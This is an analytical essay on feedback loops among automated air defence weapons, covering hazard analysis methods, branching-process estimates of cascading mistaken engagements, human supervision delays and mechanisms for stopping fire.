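The table continues the invented example of two air defence systems at neighbouring bases and adds a ship in the harbour and a command post.

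| Entry | What it takes in | What its actions produce |
|---|---|---|
| System A, a missile battery | Radar returns, tracks from B, the alert state | Interceptors, debris, radar emissions, tracks for B, firing reports |
| System B, a missile battery | Radar returns, tracks from A, the alert state | Interceptors, debris, radar emissions, tracks for A, firing reports |
| System C, a ship's gun | Radar returns from small, fast objects nearby | Shells, debris |
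| Command post | Firing reports from A and B | A higher alert state for A and B |

Such a list applies only to one arrangement of units and one version of their software. If the ship moves or a supplier updates a classifier, somebody has to revise the list.

### Draw the links and mark the closed paths

The analyst now compares every output with every input and draws an arrow wherever one system's output could become another's input. Arrows run from A to B and C because both could detect A's interceptors and debris. The ship, C, is not on the data network, but its shells climb through airspace that both batteries' radars cover, so arrows also run from C to A and B. Arrows run both ways between the batteries and the command post, which receives their firing reports and sends them alert orders. An arrow can also start and end at the same system, as with the USS El Paso's gun, which fired again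 at wreckage it had made.

A closed path is any route along the arrows that returns to its starting point. The path from A to B and back is easy to see. A longer one runs from A to the ship, then to B, and back to A. Another runs from A to the command post and back, because A's shot raises the alert state that governs A's next shot.

A mechanical procedure can show whether a large drawing contains any closed path. The analyst removes every entry that has no incoming arrows or no outgoing arrows, along with its remaining arrows, and repeats this until no such entries are left. If the whole drawing disappears, it contained no closed path. Otherwise it contains at least one, and every closed path lies among the remaining entries. Checking the paths one at a time soon becomes impractical. Three systems that all affect one another have five closed paths, and ten have more than 1.1 million.

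A missing arrow is probably the most damaging mistake at this stage, because the error carries through to every later step. It helps to require the analyst to write down why each omitted arrow was left out, for example because a hill blocks the line of sight between two batteries. A colleague can then check the reason and see when the arrow would have to go back in.

### Look for unsafe interactions between systems that work as designed

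An arrow shows that one system can affect another, but not how that effect would lead to a shot. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the American engineer Nancy Leveson developed, is an established method for working this out. As Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in *STPA Handbook*, it is meant to improve on older methods, which break a system into parts, estimate how often each part fails and combine the results. Those methods work if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together and have no feedback loops, and if an analyst can examine their interactions two at a time. Weapons that react to one another's shots can break all four conditions.

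In one of the handbook's examples, an aircraft fired a live missile by mistake even though no component had failed. A Navy pilot who was ferrying missiles aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile, as a planned test required. An antenna was in the dummy's way, and the software was designed to substitute a better-placed missile in such cases, so it fired a live one. Apparently nobody involved knew the software could do this.

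STPA has four steps. The analyst begins by naming the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to those losses. For the two bases, one hazard would be the air defences engaging objects that friendly fire has produced. The analyst then draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives orders to whom and what information comes back. Every controller, human or software, bases its orders on a "process model", which is its working picture of the situation.

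Next, the analyst considers how each order in the drawing could be unsafe. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, a set of slides on the method, lists four ways: a controller does not give a necessary order, gives an unsafe one, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. A supervisor may give a cease-fire order too late, or lift it while debris is still falling. Finally, the analyst writes scenarios that explain how each unsafe order could come about. In one, B fires at a fragment because its process model contains no record that A has just launched an interceptor. A possible remedy is for A to send B its launch data. That would add an arrow to the link diagram, which the analyst would have to check again.

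Leveson and Thomas claim that in many comparisons STPA found every accident scenario that older methods had found, plus many more, at much lower cost. They have a stake in the method, and for some of the evidence they refer readers to workshops devoted to it. They also acknowledge that a control structure does not typically capture purely physical relations, such as how close two components are. This is a problem for fire loops. When an interceptor from B crosses A's radar coverage, the link is purely physical, because no order or message passes between the two systems. An analyst who drew only the control structure could therefore miss the main link in the example unless they added the physical arrows from the link diagram.

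STPA also produces no probabilities, and its scenarios depend on what the analysts think of. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way to write these scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and reviewers looking for gaps.

The American military's standard for this work is MIL-STD-882, which the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) describes as a generic method for identifying, classifying and mitigating hazards. Its Task 209, the system-of-systems hazard analysis, fits the problem well because it searches for hazards that exist only because separate systems operate together. A buyer who wants Task 209 must name it in the contract. According to EverySpec's catalogue page, *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E*, a contract that calls for the standard without naming a task makes only Sections 3 and 4 mandatory, and Task 209 is in neither.

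Even if a contract requires this analysis, the maker of one battery may know little about the classifier in another supplier's battery. Units that first meet on an operation may have no common contract. The analysis needs someone with access to the details of every system on the list and the authority to change those systems.

The catalogue entry for the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists MIL-STD-882E with Change 1, dated 27 September 2023, as the current edition. A 2024 briefing on the National Defense Industrial Association's website reported that reviewers had identified 62 gaps in 882E, and that the Air Force would prepare a revision F if the review led to approval for one. The Department of the Air Force's safety instruction *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (May 2026) still cites 882E.

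### Branching processes and the reproduction number

Neither method gives an estimate of how far an error would travel. For that, the usual tool is a branching process, a mathematical description of events that can each cause more events of the same kind, such as infections or the splitting of atoms in a reactor. One mistaken engagement causes R more on average, each of those causes R more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, counting the first engagement, is

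1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

This gives two engagements at R = 0.5 and ten at R = 0.9. Small changes in R have a large effect near 1. For example, raising R from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the total.

Outcomes are spread unevenly around the average. Suppose R is 0.6 and the number of further engagements after each shot follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent rare events. Then 55% of first errors cause nothing further, but about 3.5% lead to ten engagements or more. The operators of such a set could easily see several isolated errors before a long chain.

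If R is above 1, the formula no longer applies, and a chain can grow until ammunition or targets run out or a stop ends it. Even so, with R = 1.2 and the same distribution, about 69% of chains die out by themselves because the first few shots happen to provoke nothing. Sornette (2026) points out in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* that a process with R above 1 grows exponentially but still produces only a finite number of events in a finite time. So in principle there is always some time to intervene, although it may be very short.

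With several systems, a single average is not enough, because A may affect B more than B affects A. Instead, a square matrix M holds one number for each ordered pair of systems: the average number of further mistaken engagements by one that a mistaken engagement by the other directly causes. If a list x gives the number of mistaken engagements by each system in one generation, then Mx gives the expected numbers for the next. Over many generations, the total changes by an average factor of R per generation, where R is the largest eigenvalue of M. When R is below 1, the expected totals for each system over all generations, starting with x, are (I − M)⁻¹x, where I is the identity matrix. This calculation includes all the closed paths without listing them individually.

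### Three systems that look safe in pairs

All the numbers in this example are invented. Each mistaken engagement by any system causes, on average, 0.6 more at each other system in range. The matrix for three systems is:

| | After an error by A | After an error by B | After an error by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further engagements by A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Further engagements by B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
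| Further engagements by C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

If only A and B are switched on, R is 0.6 and one error leads to 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 engagements in all. With C switched on as well, an error by A causes 0.6 engagements at B and another 0.6 at C, so R is 1.2. The expected numbers then develop like this:

| Mistaken engagements | Two systems | Three systems |
|---|---|---|
| First error | 1 | 1 |
| Next generation | 0.6 | 1.2 |
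| Generation after that | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| Total after ten further generations | 2.5 | 32 |

An inspector who tested A with B, B with C and A with C would get an R of 0.6 each time and might reasonably approve every pair. But R for all three together is 1.2, so an error could still set off a growing chain of engagements. In general, if N systems all affect one another with the same strength c, R is c(N − 1). For ten systems to stay below 1, each link would have to be weaker than about 0.11.

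Analysts can also use the matrix to compare remedies. If A and C move out of each other's range but both can still affect B, R falls from 1.2 to 0.85, and an error leads to about six or eight engagements, depending on where it starts. When all three links are equally strong, as they are here, cutting one lowers R by about 29%, whatever their strength. Such comparisons can be useful even when the numbers in the matrix are rough.

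When the links are unequal, an accident can be large even if R is below 1. Suppose an error by A causes two further engagements at B, while an error by B causes only 0.3 at A. For two systems, R is the square root of the product, about 0.77. (The product is the growth per round trip, as with the two booksellers' pricing formulas.) The chain dies out, but an error that starts at A leads to an average of 7.5 engagements in total. If A instead causes three engagements at B, and each of those causes three at C, with no arrow leading back, R is zero but the expected total is 13. Assessors therefore need both R and the expected total.

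### Where the numbers in the matrix would come from

Each link's contribution to a matrix entry is a product of several quantities. In the debris link from A to B, again with invented values, A's hit produces six large fragments on average, half of them fall where B's radar can detect them, and B's classifier labels one in five of those as rockets. If the rules always permit fire at a rocket, this link contributes 6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 to the entry. Any other links from A to B, such as shared tracks, add to that total.

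The factors need different kinds of evidence. Radar recordings from test firings could give the number of fragments, a terrain simulation the share in view, and the supplier's tests the classifier's error rate, if those tests included debris. The firing rules are written down, so that factor at least should be certain.

Errors in the three factors multiply. If each factor is uncertain by a factor of two, the entry could be anywhere from 0.075 to 4.8. The extremes are unlikely, but doubling just one factor in both directions between two systems would raise R from 0.6 to 1.2. A single best guess is therefore a poor basis for approval. If the plausible range for R extends above 1, it is prudent to assume that a chain could grow.

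### Rare errors and many observations

R describes what follows a first error, so an assessment also needs an estimate of how many first errors will occur. If a classifier mislabels a friendly object as a threat an average of once per million observations, the expected number of errors over two million observations is two. The chance of at least one is about 86% if the errors are independent. The Defense Science Board made the same argument about Patriot.

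In the example above, two first errors would lead to about five mistaken engagements with two systems switched on. With all three on, each first error has about a 31% chance of starting a chain that keeps growing, so an error rate that sounds negligible would give about a 47% chance of at least one such chain.

The result depends heavily on what counts as an observation. If software reclassifies a track every five seconds, it makes 120 decisions about an aircraft that is in view for ten minutes. An error rate of one in a million per decision could then be as high as one in 8,000 per aircraft, or stay close to one in a million if decisions about the same aircraft almost always agree. Suppliers who quote an error rate should have to state whether it is per decision or per aircraft.

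### How the same ratio has fared in financial markets

The model needs testing against real data, and the best data on events that trigger one another come from finance. A price change can trigger further price changes, and exchanges record millions of them. Finance researchers estimate the average number of price changes that one price change directly triggers. They call this number the branching ratio, n, and it is the same quantity as R.

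Most of them use a Hawkes process, which is a branching process in continuous time. The rate of events at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ h(t − tᵢ).

Here μ is the rate of events with outside causes, such as news. The sum runs over all earlier events, at times tᵢ. The function h describes how much one event raises the rate of later ones and how quickly that influence fades. The area under h is n. A fitting program searches for the μ and h that make the recorded times most probable.

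Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, applied this to 24 million price changes between 1998 and 2010 in the E-mini S&P 500, a heavily traded American stock-index future. They used windows of 10 to 30 minutes and found a ratio of about 0.3 until mid-2000 and between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007, a rise they linked to algorithmic trading. They also compared two sharp falls in 2010. On 27 April, after a rating agency had downgraded Greek debt, the ratio stayed in its usual range. In the flash crash of 6 May, it rose from an average of 0.72 to a peak of 0.95. This is encouraging because it suggests that the ratio can distinguish price changes caused by news from those caused by earlier price changes.

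Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same contract and found that the ratio had stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011, with no rise. They attributed the different result to how long one price change was assumed to influence another. Filimonov and Sornette had assumed that this influence fades quickly and had analysed at most half an hour at a time. Hardiman and colleagues allowed it to fade slowly and used two-month periods. They also applied the earlier method to simulated markets with a true ratio of exactly 1. It gave values below 1 that rose over the years, much like the original finding, because traders' reactions had sped up and more of the influence fell within the half-hour window.

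Filimonov and Sornette (2013) replied in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* that long periods introduce their own error, because trading is busier on some days than on others for outside reasons. They simulated events that never triggered one another but whose rate switched between levels. The model treated the busy periods as chains, so the fitted ratio came out near 1 although the true value was 0.

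The dispute has continued. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, again estimated 1, using a method that does not depend on the assumed shape of h. Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019), in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, let the outside rate vary over time and strongly rejected 1. Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette (2021), in *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates*, found that treating the outside rate as constant makes little difference in windows of up to two hours but can add as much as 0.3 to the estimate in windows of several days. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), which assumes a fast fade, fits Chicago exchange data and gets about 0.80. *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* (2026) describes the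 question as still debated after more than a decade. The objection about changing outside rates seems stronger to me, though Sornette is an author of all three papers that make it.

The estimate also depends on how an event is defined. *Event definition and the branching ratio* (Lee, 2026) examined eight heavily traded American stocks, most of them with the smallest possible gap between buying and selling prices. In such stocks, about half of the recorded changes in the best national prices are brief artefacts, many of them caused by updates from different exchanges reaching the central feed at slightly different times. One real price move then appears as two events less than a millisecond apart, and the second is counted as triggered by the first. The raw data gave about three times as much triggering within one second as the cleaned data.

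### Why a military estimate is less certain still

Each of these problems has a military counterpart. A trial that followed each shot for one minute would measure the effect of debris but miss most of the effect of a raised alert. During a real raid, many batteries fire at once because of the enemy, and an analyst who looked only at shot times could mistake this for a chain. If the analyst counted each interceptor in a salvo as a separate event, instead of counting the single decision to fire, R would be too high.

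Causes can be easier to trace among weapons than in markets, where researchers have to infer from timing alone which price change caused which. A battery can log the track it fired at, the classifier's score and the state of alert, and an investigator with those logs from every system could often trace a shot directly to its cause. For this to work, designers must build in the logging, and the owners of the different systems must be willing to share the logs.

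Changing thresholds are a more serious problem, because the simple model assumes that R stays the same throughout a chain. Suppose three systems affect one another with a strength of 0.4 in quiet conditions, and of 0.6 once a first shot has raised the alert and lowered the score needed to fire. R is 0.8 before the first shot and 1.2 after it. An analyst who relied on measurements from quiet conditions would underestimate the risk, even if those measurements were accurate. The analyst can make a separate matrix for each alert state, but must then also estimate how quickly the systems move between states. Sornette simulated a related case, a short burst at n = 1.35 within a record that otherwise ran at 0.65. A model with constant n typically gave an estimate of 0.96, which made a period of real growth look barely stable.

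Correlated errors can let a chain grow even when the average strength looks safe. Suppose two systems affect each other with a strength of 0.5 on nine days out of ten and 1.5 on the tenth, when rain makes debris harder to tell from rockets. The average is 0.6, but the rain affects both systems at once, so a chain can grow on the tenth day. Shared software can also make errors correlated. Correlation makes the exposure calculation less reliable too, because two expected errors could mean two accidents months apart, or a long period without any followed by a dozen in one afternoon.

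Combat data cannot settle these matters, because there are too few known cases and estimates from small samples vary widely. Sornette obtained ratios of 1.41, 1.21 and 1.32 from three successive stretches of a simulated record whose true ratio was 1.10. Some methods from finance also do not carry over to several systems at once. *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), a review, notes that Hardiman and Bouchaud's formula applies to a single type of event and has no simple extension to more. Exercises can supply some of the missing data, but the number of trials limits what they can prove about R.

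Measuring R while a chain is running would come too late to help much. In the 2015 outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in South Korea, according to Sornette, infections passed on by hospital patients had collapsed by 28 May, about two weeks before the standard running estimate of R fell below 1. Epidemiologists could wait for more cases, but waiting for more data on a chain of mistaken engagements means letting the systems fire again.

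## How much time there is to interrupt a loop

If R may be above 1, the harm depends on how many reaction intervals pass before the firing stops. The reaction interval is the time from one engagement to the further engagements it causes. The stop time is the time from the first mistaken engagement to the last shot. A stop time of one minute could be harmless for systems with a long reaction interval and disastrous for systems with a short one.

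### Dividing stop time by the reaction interval

If the stop time is T and the reaction interval is τ, a chain gets through n = T/τ generations after the first shot, rounded down. The expected number of mistaken engagements, counting the first, is

1 + R + R² + … + Rⁿ = (Rⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(R − 1).

In the invented example of three air defence systems, R was 1.2. If each shot takes 2 seconds to provoke the next ones, stopping the loop after 20 seconds allows ten further generations and about 32 expected engagements, while stopping it after 4 seconds allows two further generations and about 4.

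| Stop time | Two systems (R = 0.6) | Three systems (R = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 10 seconds | 2.4 | 9.9 |
| 20 seconds | 2.5 | 32 |
| 30 seconds | 2.5 | 87 |
| 60 seconds | 2.5 | 1,400 |

With two systems, stopping the loop quickly prevents about half an engagement. With three, the size of each new generation doubles roughly every 7.6 seconds, so a delay of a few seconds matters a great deal.

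These figures don't account for ammunition limits. Three real batteries would run out of missiles long before 1,400 engagements, and perhaps before 32. The formula also assumes that every reaction interval is exactly 2 seconds and that a system can begin any number of engagements at once.

The average of 32 combines two very different outcomes. The 69% of chains that die out by themselves average about five engagements in the first 20 seconds, while the other 31% average about 90. A supervisor would therefore tend to face either a short burst that ends without help or a chain much larger than the average.

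Links can also differ in speed. Suppose debris and shared tracks act within seconds and give an R of 0.8 by themselves, while a raised alert adds 0.4 over several minutes. The total R is still 1.2, but the fast links produce a burst of about five engagements that dies out, and the raised alert leads to about two more such bursts minutes later. A supervisor who lowered the alert in time could prevent everything after the first burst.

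### Published reaction times

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) examined 28 air defence systems and collected response times where they could find them. They use "response time" to mean the time a system can take between detecting a target and engaging it in automatic mode. The separate *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) contains the entries behind the study and gives "no data available" where they found no figure.

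| System | Type | Reported response time |
|---|---|---|
| Goalkeeper | Close-in gun | 5–6 seconds |
| Crotale, Kashtan-M, Pantsir-S1, Rapier FSC | Other close-in systems | About 6 seconds |
| S-400 | Area defence missile | 9–10 seconds |
| AK-630M | Close-in gun | No data available |
| Patriot | Area defence missile | "Short", according to NATO |
| SAMP/T | Ballistic missile defence | "Extremely quick", according to its maker |

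Much of this information comes from manufacturers' marketing, news reports and military equipment websites. Bode and Watts have not observed the systems in operation, and they describe their entries as indicative rather than definite. For the Harpy loitering munition, the published figure is how long it can stay in the air, not how long it takes to dive on a radar after finding it.

The example's reaction interval of 2 seconds is shorter than any number in the table. Tripling it to 6 seconds would reduce the expected engagements before a stop at 20 seconds from 32 to about 5. The real interval could be even longer, because an interceptor has to fly and debris has to spread before another system can react to them. It could also be shorter, because a battery that receives a finished track over a data network has less work to do, and the Goalkeeper automatically selects its next target after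 dealing with the last. The result depends heavily on the interval, so an assessor should measure it for the particular set of systems.

Response time measures how quickly a weapon starts firing. Watts and Bode's catalogue has no heading for how quickly a weapon stops firing, which buyers need to know just as much.

A chain of engagements gives a supervisor more than one chance to intervene, so someone who fails to stop the first shot may still prevent the fourth. Bode and Watts doubt that a person can deliberate and, if necessary, abort an attack within about six seconds. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, similarly argues that a supervisor becomes "at best irrelevant and at worst dangerous" once the decision cycle is faster than human reactions. Both arguments are convincing for a single shot, but Leys's comparison with flash crashes fits a fire loop only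 if the whole chain, and not just each shot, is over before the supervisor can react.

### Noticing the problem

Stop time has up to six parts. Somebody must notice a problem, understand it, decide to stop and send the order. The systems must then carry out the order, and munitions already in the air must come down. The last part counts only if those munitions can still select a target or trigger another system.

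Stopping a loop might take 20 seconds, for example: five for the crew to notice it, eight to understand it, four to decide what to do, two to send the order and one for the systems to carry it out. Records of real crews suggest that it would take longer.

People who have had nothing to do for hours find it hard to notice when something goes wrong. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with Patriot and other air defence systems for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) reports that, after the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked how to establish vigilance at the right moment. The general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

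According to Hawley, people are poor at watching for rare events over long periods, and automation often gives them more indicators to watch while leaving them less to do. When something abnormal happens, people supervising an automated system detect it later than people who have been running the system by hand, and they take longer to regain control. Simulator practice is of limited help because the extreme situations that require a person to intervene are also the hardest to simulate.

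Automation bias lengthens the delay. It grows after a long run of correct results, because checks that never find an error start to seem pointless. Hawley writes that the Army became complacent about Patriot's automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War, despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, and then reduced its crews' experience and training. He had warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper. In 2004, as he recalls it, a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003.

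The Army has since changed its training and now teaches crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reports that the same kinds of incident still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when a test departed from its script. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

This is one insider's account, though it agrees with the wider research he cites on people and automation. It is good evidence that supervision is slow and unreliable, but contains no measured times to put into the formula. It also concerns crews who watch a single system. Someone supervising three would have to notice a pattern across all of them, for instance that system B's "rocket" appeared where system A's interceptor had just exploded. A useful experiment would start a false engagement without warning, late in a long, quiet shift, and time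 how long the supervisor took to press stop.

### Understanding it, and why a supervisor may not know that a stop is needed

The operators at Three Mile Island took more than two hours to find a valve that had stuck open, although Scharre notes that they reacted quickly and switched on an emergency cooling system themselves. The light for the stuck valve had failed, and a repair tag for an unrelated system covered the light that would have shown that a second valve was wrongly closed. The operators could see that temperature and pressure were rising but not why, and some of their next actions were wrong in hindsight.

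Being close to the machine does not always help people understand a fault in time. The Apollo 13 astronauts heard a bang and felt a jolt when an oxygen tank exploded, yet they and the controllers on the ground needed 17 minutes to find the cause of the strange instrument readings. In 2009, the pilots of Air France Flight 447 recognised within 11 seconds of the autopilot disconnecting that they had lost their airspeed readings. But they then misread the aircraft's behaviour until it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

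Ordering a cease-fire is simpler than repairing a reactor because it works whatever the cause of the firing, so the supervisor only needs to recognise that the shots are mistakes. That may still be impossible from a screen on which the system seems to be defending against an attack. The evidence of a mistake is in other information. For example, there might be no reports of an enemy launch, nothing might have landed on the base, or a neighbouring battery might have fired a few seconds before each new threat appeared. Without access to such information, the supervisor has no reason to press the stop button, even if it works.

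On 3 July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Bode and Watts, the airliner appeared on radar at 10:47 a.m. and the captain decided to fire at 10:51, which left about four minutes to correct the misidentification. His crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter. They told him it was descending when it was climbing, apparently in part because the ship's combat system had automatically given it a new track number, and its old number now belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier.

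The frigate USS Sides had the same radar data, but its captain judged that the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. Specialists aboard the Sides identified the airliner's civilian transponder code at almost the same moment that the Vincennes fired, so four minutes was just too short for the correct identification to help. Because people decided to fire, the case is evidence about how long people take to understand a situation, not about how quickly a crew can interrupt an automatic weapon.

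### Deciding to stop

A supervisor who suspects an error may still hesitate, because stopping during a real attack leaves the base undefended. Suppose that a minute without defence in a real attack would do ten times as much harm as another minute of mistaken fire. Stopping is then better only if the probability that the shots are mistakes is above 10/11, or about 91%. About 18% of Patriot's engagements in 2003 were errors, so a supervisor who knew only that figure would have let the system fire.

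A growing chain lowers the threshold, because each minute of mistaken fire does more damage than the one before. But the supervisor does not know R and cannot tell from the first few shots whether a chain is growing.

Unnecessary caution is also risky. After the second Patriot shootdown, the US Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire on their own judgement, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this essentially removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission. Luckily, Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles at targets that Patriot had to defend.

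Operators can use knowledge from outside the system to judge quickly whether an attack is real. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way to the Soviet Union. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack, because a first strike with only five missiles made no sense to him. He was right; the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches. A fire loop would be harder to recognise this way, because the number of incoming objects would grow, as it would in a real attack.

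People can be slow to decide even when the evidence is strong. The officer in charge of the watch on the USS Gettysburg let almost five minutes pass after the radio call to stop shooting. A loop with a reaction interval of 10 seconds would go through almost 30 generations in that time.

### From the order to the last munition

The supervised weapons that Scharre described in 2016 were on crewed ships, bases and vehicles. Their operators had wired connections to them and could disable them by hand if the software failed. A remote supervisor depends on a radio link and on software, so a single fault or cyberattack could both make the weapon fire when it shouldn't and block the order to stop.

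If each of the three systems in the example has its own supervisor, one supervisor may be able to end the chain. With system C switched off, R for the other two is only 0.6. If C stops after 10 seconds and nobody stops A or B, the chain dies out after an expected total of about 15 engagements. It is therefore better for each supervisor to stop their own system at once than to wait until all three agree, at least when no real attack is under way. However, if R for the remaining two systems were above 1, the chain could keep growing.

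How easily an operator can interrupt a system depends on its design. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot's automatic mode is that it gives operators few points at which to influence an engagement without leaving the mode altogether. The crew can still abort a missile in flight, but that option is of little use if nobody discovers the error before impact. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who did not abort the missile that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003. Hawley thinks this was unfair because he believes the crew did not know that the missile had found no ballistic missile and had homed in on an aircraft instead.

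Munitions already in the air can make the last part of stop time by far the longest. A Harpy selects its target after launch, and according to Scharre, it may not be recallable. If a chain launched several Harpies, mistaken engagements could continue for more than two and a half hours even if all further launches stopped immediately.

### Damage potential

Damage potential is the harm a failing weapon could do before a person corrects it. Scharre gives no formula for it, but if one weapon keeps repeating an error, the number of mistaken engagements is at most its rate of engagement multiplied by the delay before correction, or the number its onboard ammunition allows, whichever is smaller. The hazard of the task determines how much harm each engagement does, and the weapon's reach determines how many wrong targets are available.

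The Goalkeeper fires 4,200 rounds a minute, or 70 a second. If its supervisor took five seconds longer to react, it could fire up to 350 more rounds, as long as the magazine held them.

Scharre illustrates the other factors with four weapons that attack radars, including two hypothetical drones. All four could have the same seeker with the same flaw.

| Weapon | Freedom to find a wrong target | Wrong targets before correction |
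|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | A narrow area for a few minutes | One per launch |
| Harpy | A wide area for over 2.5 hours | One per launch |
| Drone that needs approval for each shot | A wide area, but a person sees each target first | Probably one, if the person then stops approving |
| Drone that needs no approval | Possibly thousands of miles over 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

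He adds that, in case of a common-mode failure, a military must consider the combined damage potential of all weapons of one type in use at once. For a fire loop, the total should include every system a chain could reach, whatever its type.

### Whether the engagement needs machine speed at all

Much of this danger would disappear if a person approved every shot. The usual objection is that this is sometimes impossible because the incoming weapon is too fast. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, crosses the Goalkeeper's two-kilometre range in under seven seconds. But someone running at 5 metres per second needs 100 seconds to cover half a kilometre. Scharre considers the case for fully autonomous weapons against people on foot very weak, because approval adds little delay compared with the time attackers need to close the distance. Approval can also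 be quick, since a homing missile steers itself and the person only has to confirm the target.

Operators of the American C-RAM system confirm each rocket or mortar round before the system fires, so human approval is possible even against some fast targets. Claims that a weapon is too fast for human approval therefore need checking case by case.

A person needs more time to make a good decision than to press a button. Scharre compares this with chess, where teams of people and computers had beaten computers playing alone. In games with only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, however, the person added nothing and could introduce errors. He expected people to need more time per move to be useful as the programs improved. The comparison is imperfect, because a chess program has complete information about the board, whereas an air defence crew may have information its system lacks, such as which friendly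 aircraft are due back.

| Weapon and target | Is there time to approve each shot? |
|---|---|
| Ground weapon against people on foot | Yes |
| Loitering munition or drone against radars | Usually, if it has a radio link |
| Patriot against aircraft | Usually |
| C-RAM against rockets and mortar rounds | Yes, in the practice Scharre describes |
| Close-in gun against anti-ship missiles | Often not |
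| Missile defence against many ballistic missiles at once | No |

The main argument for autonomy in loitering munitions and drones is the risk that an enemy will jam their communications, rather than the need for speed. Scharre thinks a person in a nearby aircraft could often still approve targets over a short-range link that resists jamming.

Patriot's history also supports the objection. Its automatic mode took its engagement logic from Safeguard, an American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley's early studies found the mode unsuitable against aircraft, which fly in more crowded and ambiguous conditions, and the Army's first instructions were not to use it. But he accepts that large ballistic missile attacks require a high degree of automation, because operators could not keep up if they insisted on controlling every step.

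The time available depends on how the system classifies the object, so a misclassification can shorten it. An aircraft such as a Tornado usually leaves time for checks, but the crew of the Patriot battery that shot one down in 2003 thought they were facing a missile.

A fire loop could also reduce the time available for human approval, even if the enemy's behaviour doesn't change. A battery that normally deals with slow drones has time for approval, but it may not once a neighbouring battery starts firing and the objects on its screen are interceptors and falling debris, which move faster. An assessor who relies on the usual target being slow should therefore repeat the calculation for the fastest object that friendly fire could put in front of the system.

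## Mechanisms that stop firing, and how each can fail

When there is no time for a person to approve every shot, designers and commanders can still lower R, lengthen the reaction interval or shorten the stop time. All of these measures weaken defence to some degree, because most things that keep a weapon from firing at debris also make it slower or less likely to fire at a missile. Mechanisms that act before the first shot tend to weaken it least.

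### Limits on area, duration and target type

In *Increasing complexity*, a study for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) argue that the user of an autonomous weapon should be able to limit how long it operates, where, and against which types of target. Their reasons are legal and moral, because a user who cannot predict where a weapon will fire cannot judge an attack in advance. These limits also affect fire loops.

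An area limit weakens or removes links. In the example, moving A and C out of each other's range lowered R from 1.2 to 0.85. Separate firing sectors could have a similar effect if they keep each battery's interceptors out of the other's radar coverage. A limit on target types can take a system out of the chain. If the expected threat consists of slow drones, a commander could bar B from firing at anything its classifier labels a rocket or missile. Debris would then rarely trigger B, and R would fall to about 0.6. A time limit doesn't change R, but it reduces the number of first errors. Systems that are on for six hours a day instead of 24 will make about a quarter as many, if friendly traffic is spread evenly over the day.

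The drawback is that B can no longer stop a real rocket. In 2003, narrower criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles might have kept a Patriot battery from shooting down a British Tornado, but a ban on engaging such missiles would have left the battery unable to defend itself against them.

A limit on target types applies only to the label the classifier assigns, so B will still fire at a fragment that its classifier calls a drone. Limits also go out of date. Kayser and Pletsch note that some existing weapons make the user set new limits for each mission, while others offer a few preprogrammed modes. Preset modes make it easier to keep using yesterday's settings when the day's friendly flights are different. An outdated limit is much harder to spot in a log than a shot outside the permitted sector, because every shot complies with the outdated limit.

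### Independent confirmation before firing

Suppose each system in the example needs confirmation from a second source before it fires, and this reduces each effect from 0.6 to 0.4. R for the three systems falls from 1.2 to 0.8, and the expected total is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 engagements. Confirmation also slows the loop. If it lengthens the reaction interval from two seconds to four, five further generations fit into the first 20 seconds instead of ten.

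| Check before firing | R | Reaction interval | Expected engagements in 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 2 seconds | 32 |
| Takes 2 seconds, catches nothing | 1.2 | 4 seconds | 9.9 |
| Instant, cuts each effect to 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 seconds | 4.6 |
| Takes 2 seconds, cuts each effect to 0.4 | 0.8 | 4 seconds | 3.7 |

Even a useless check removes two thirds of the mistaken engagements in this period, although the chain can still grow afterwards.

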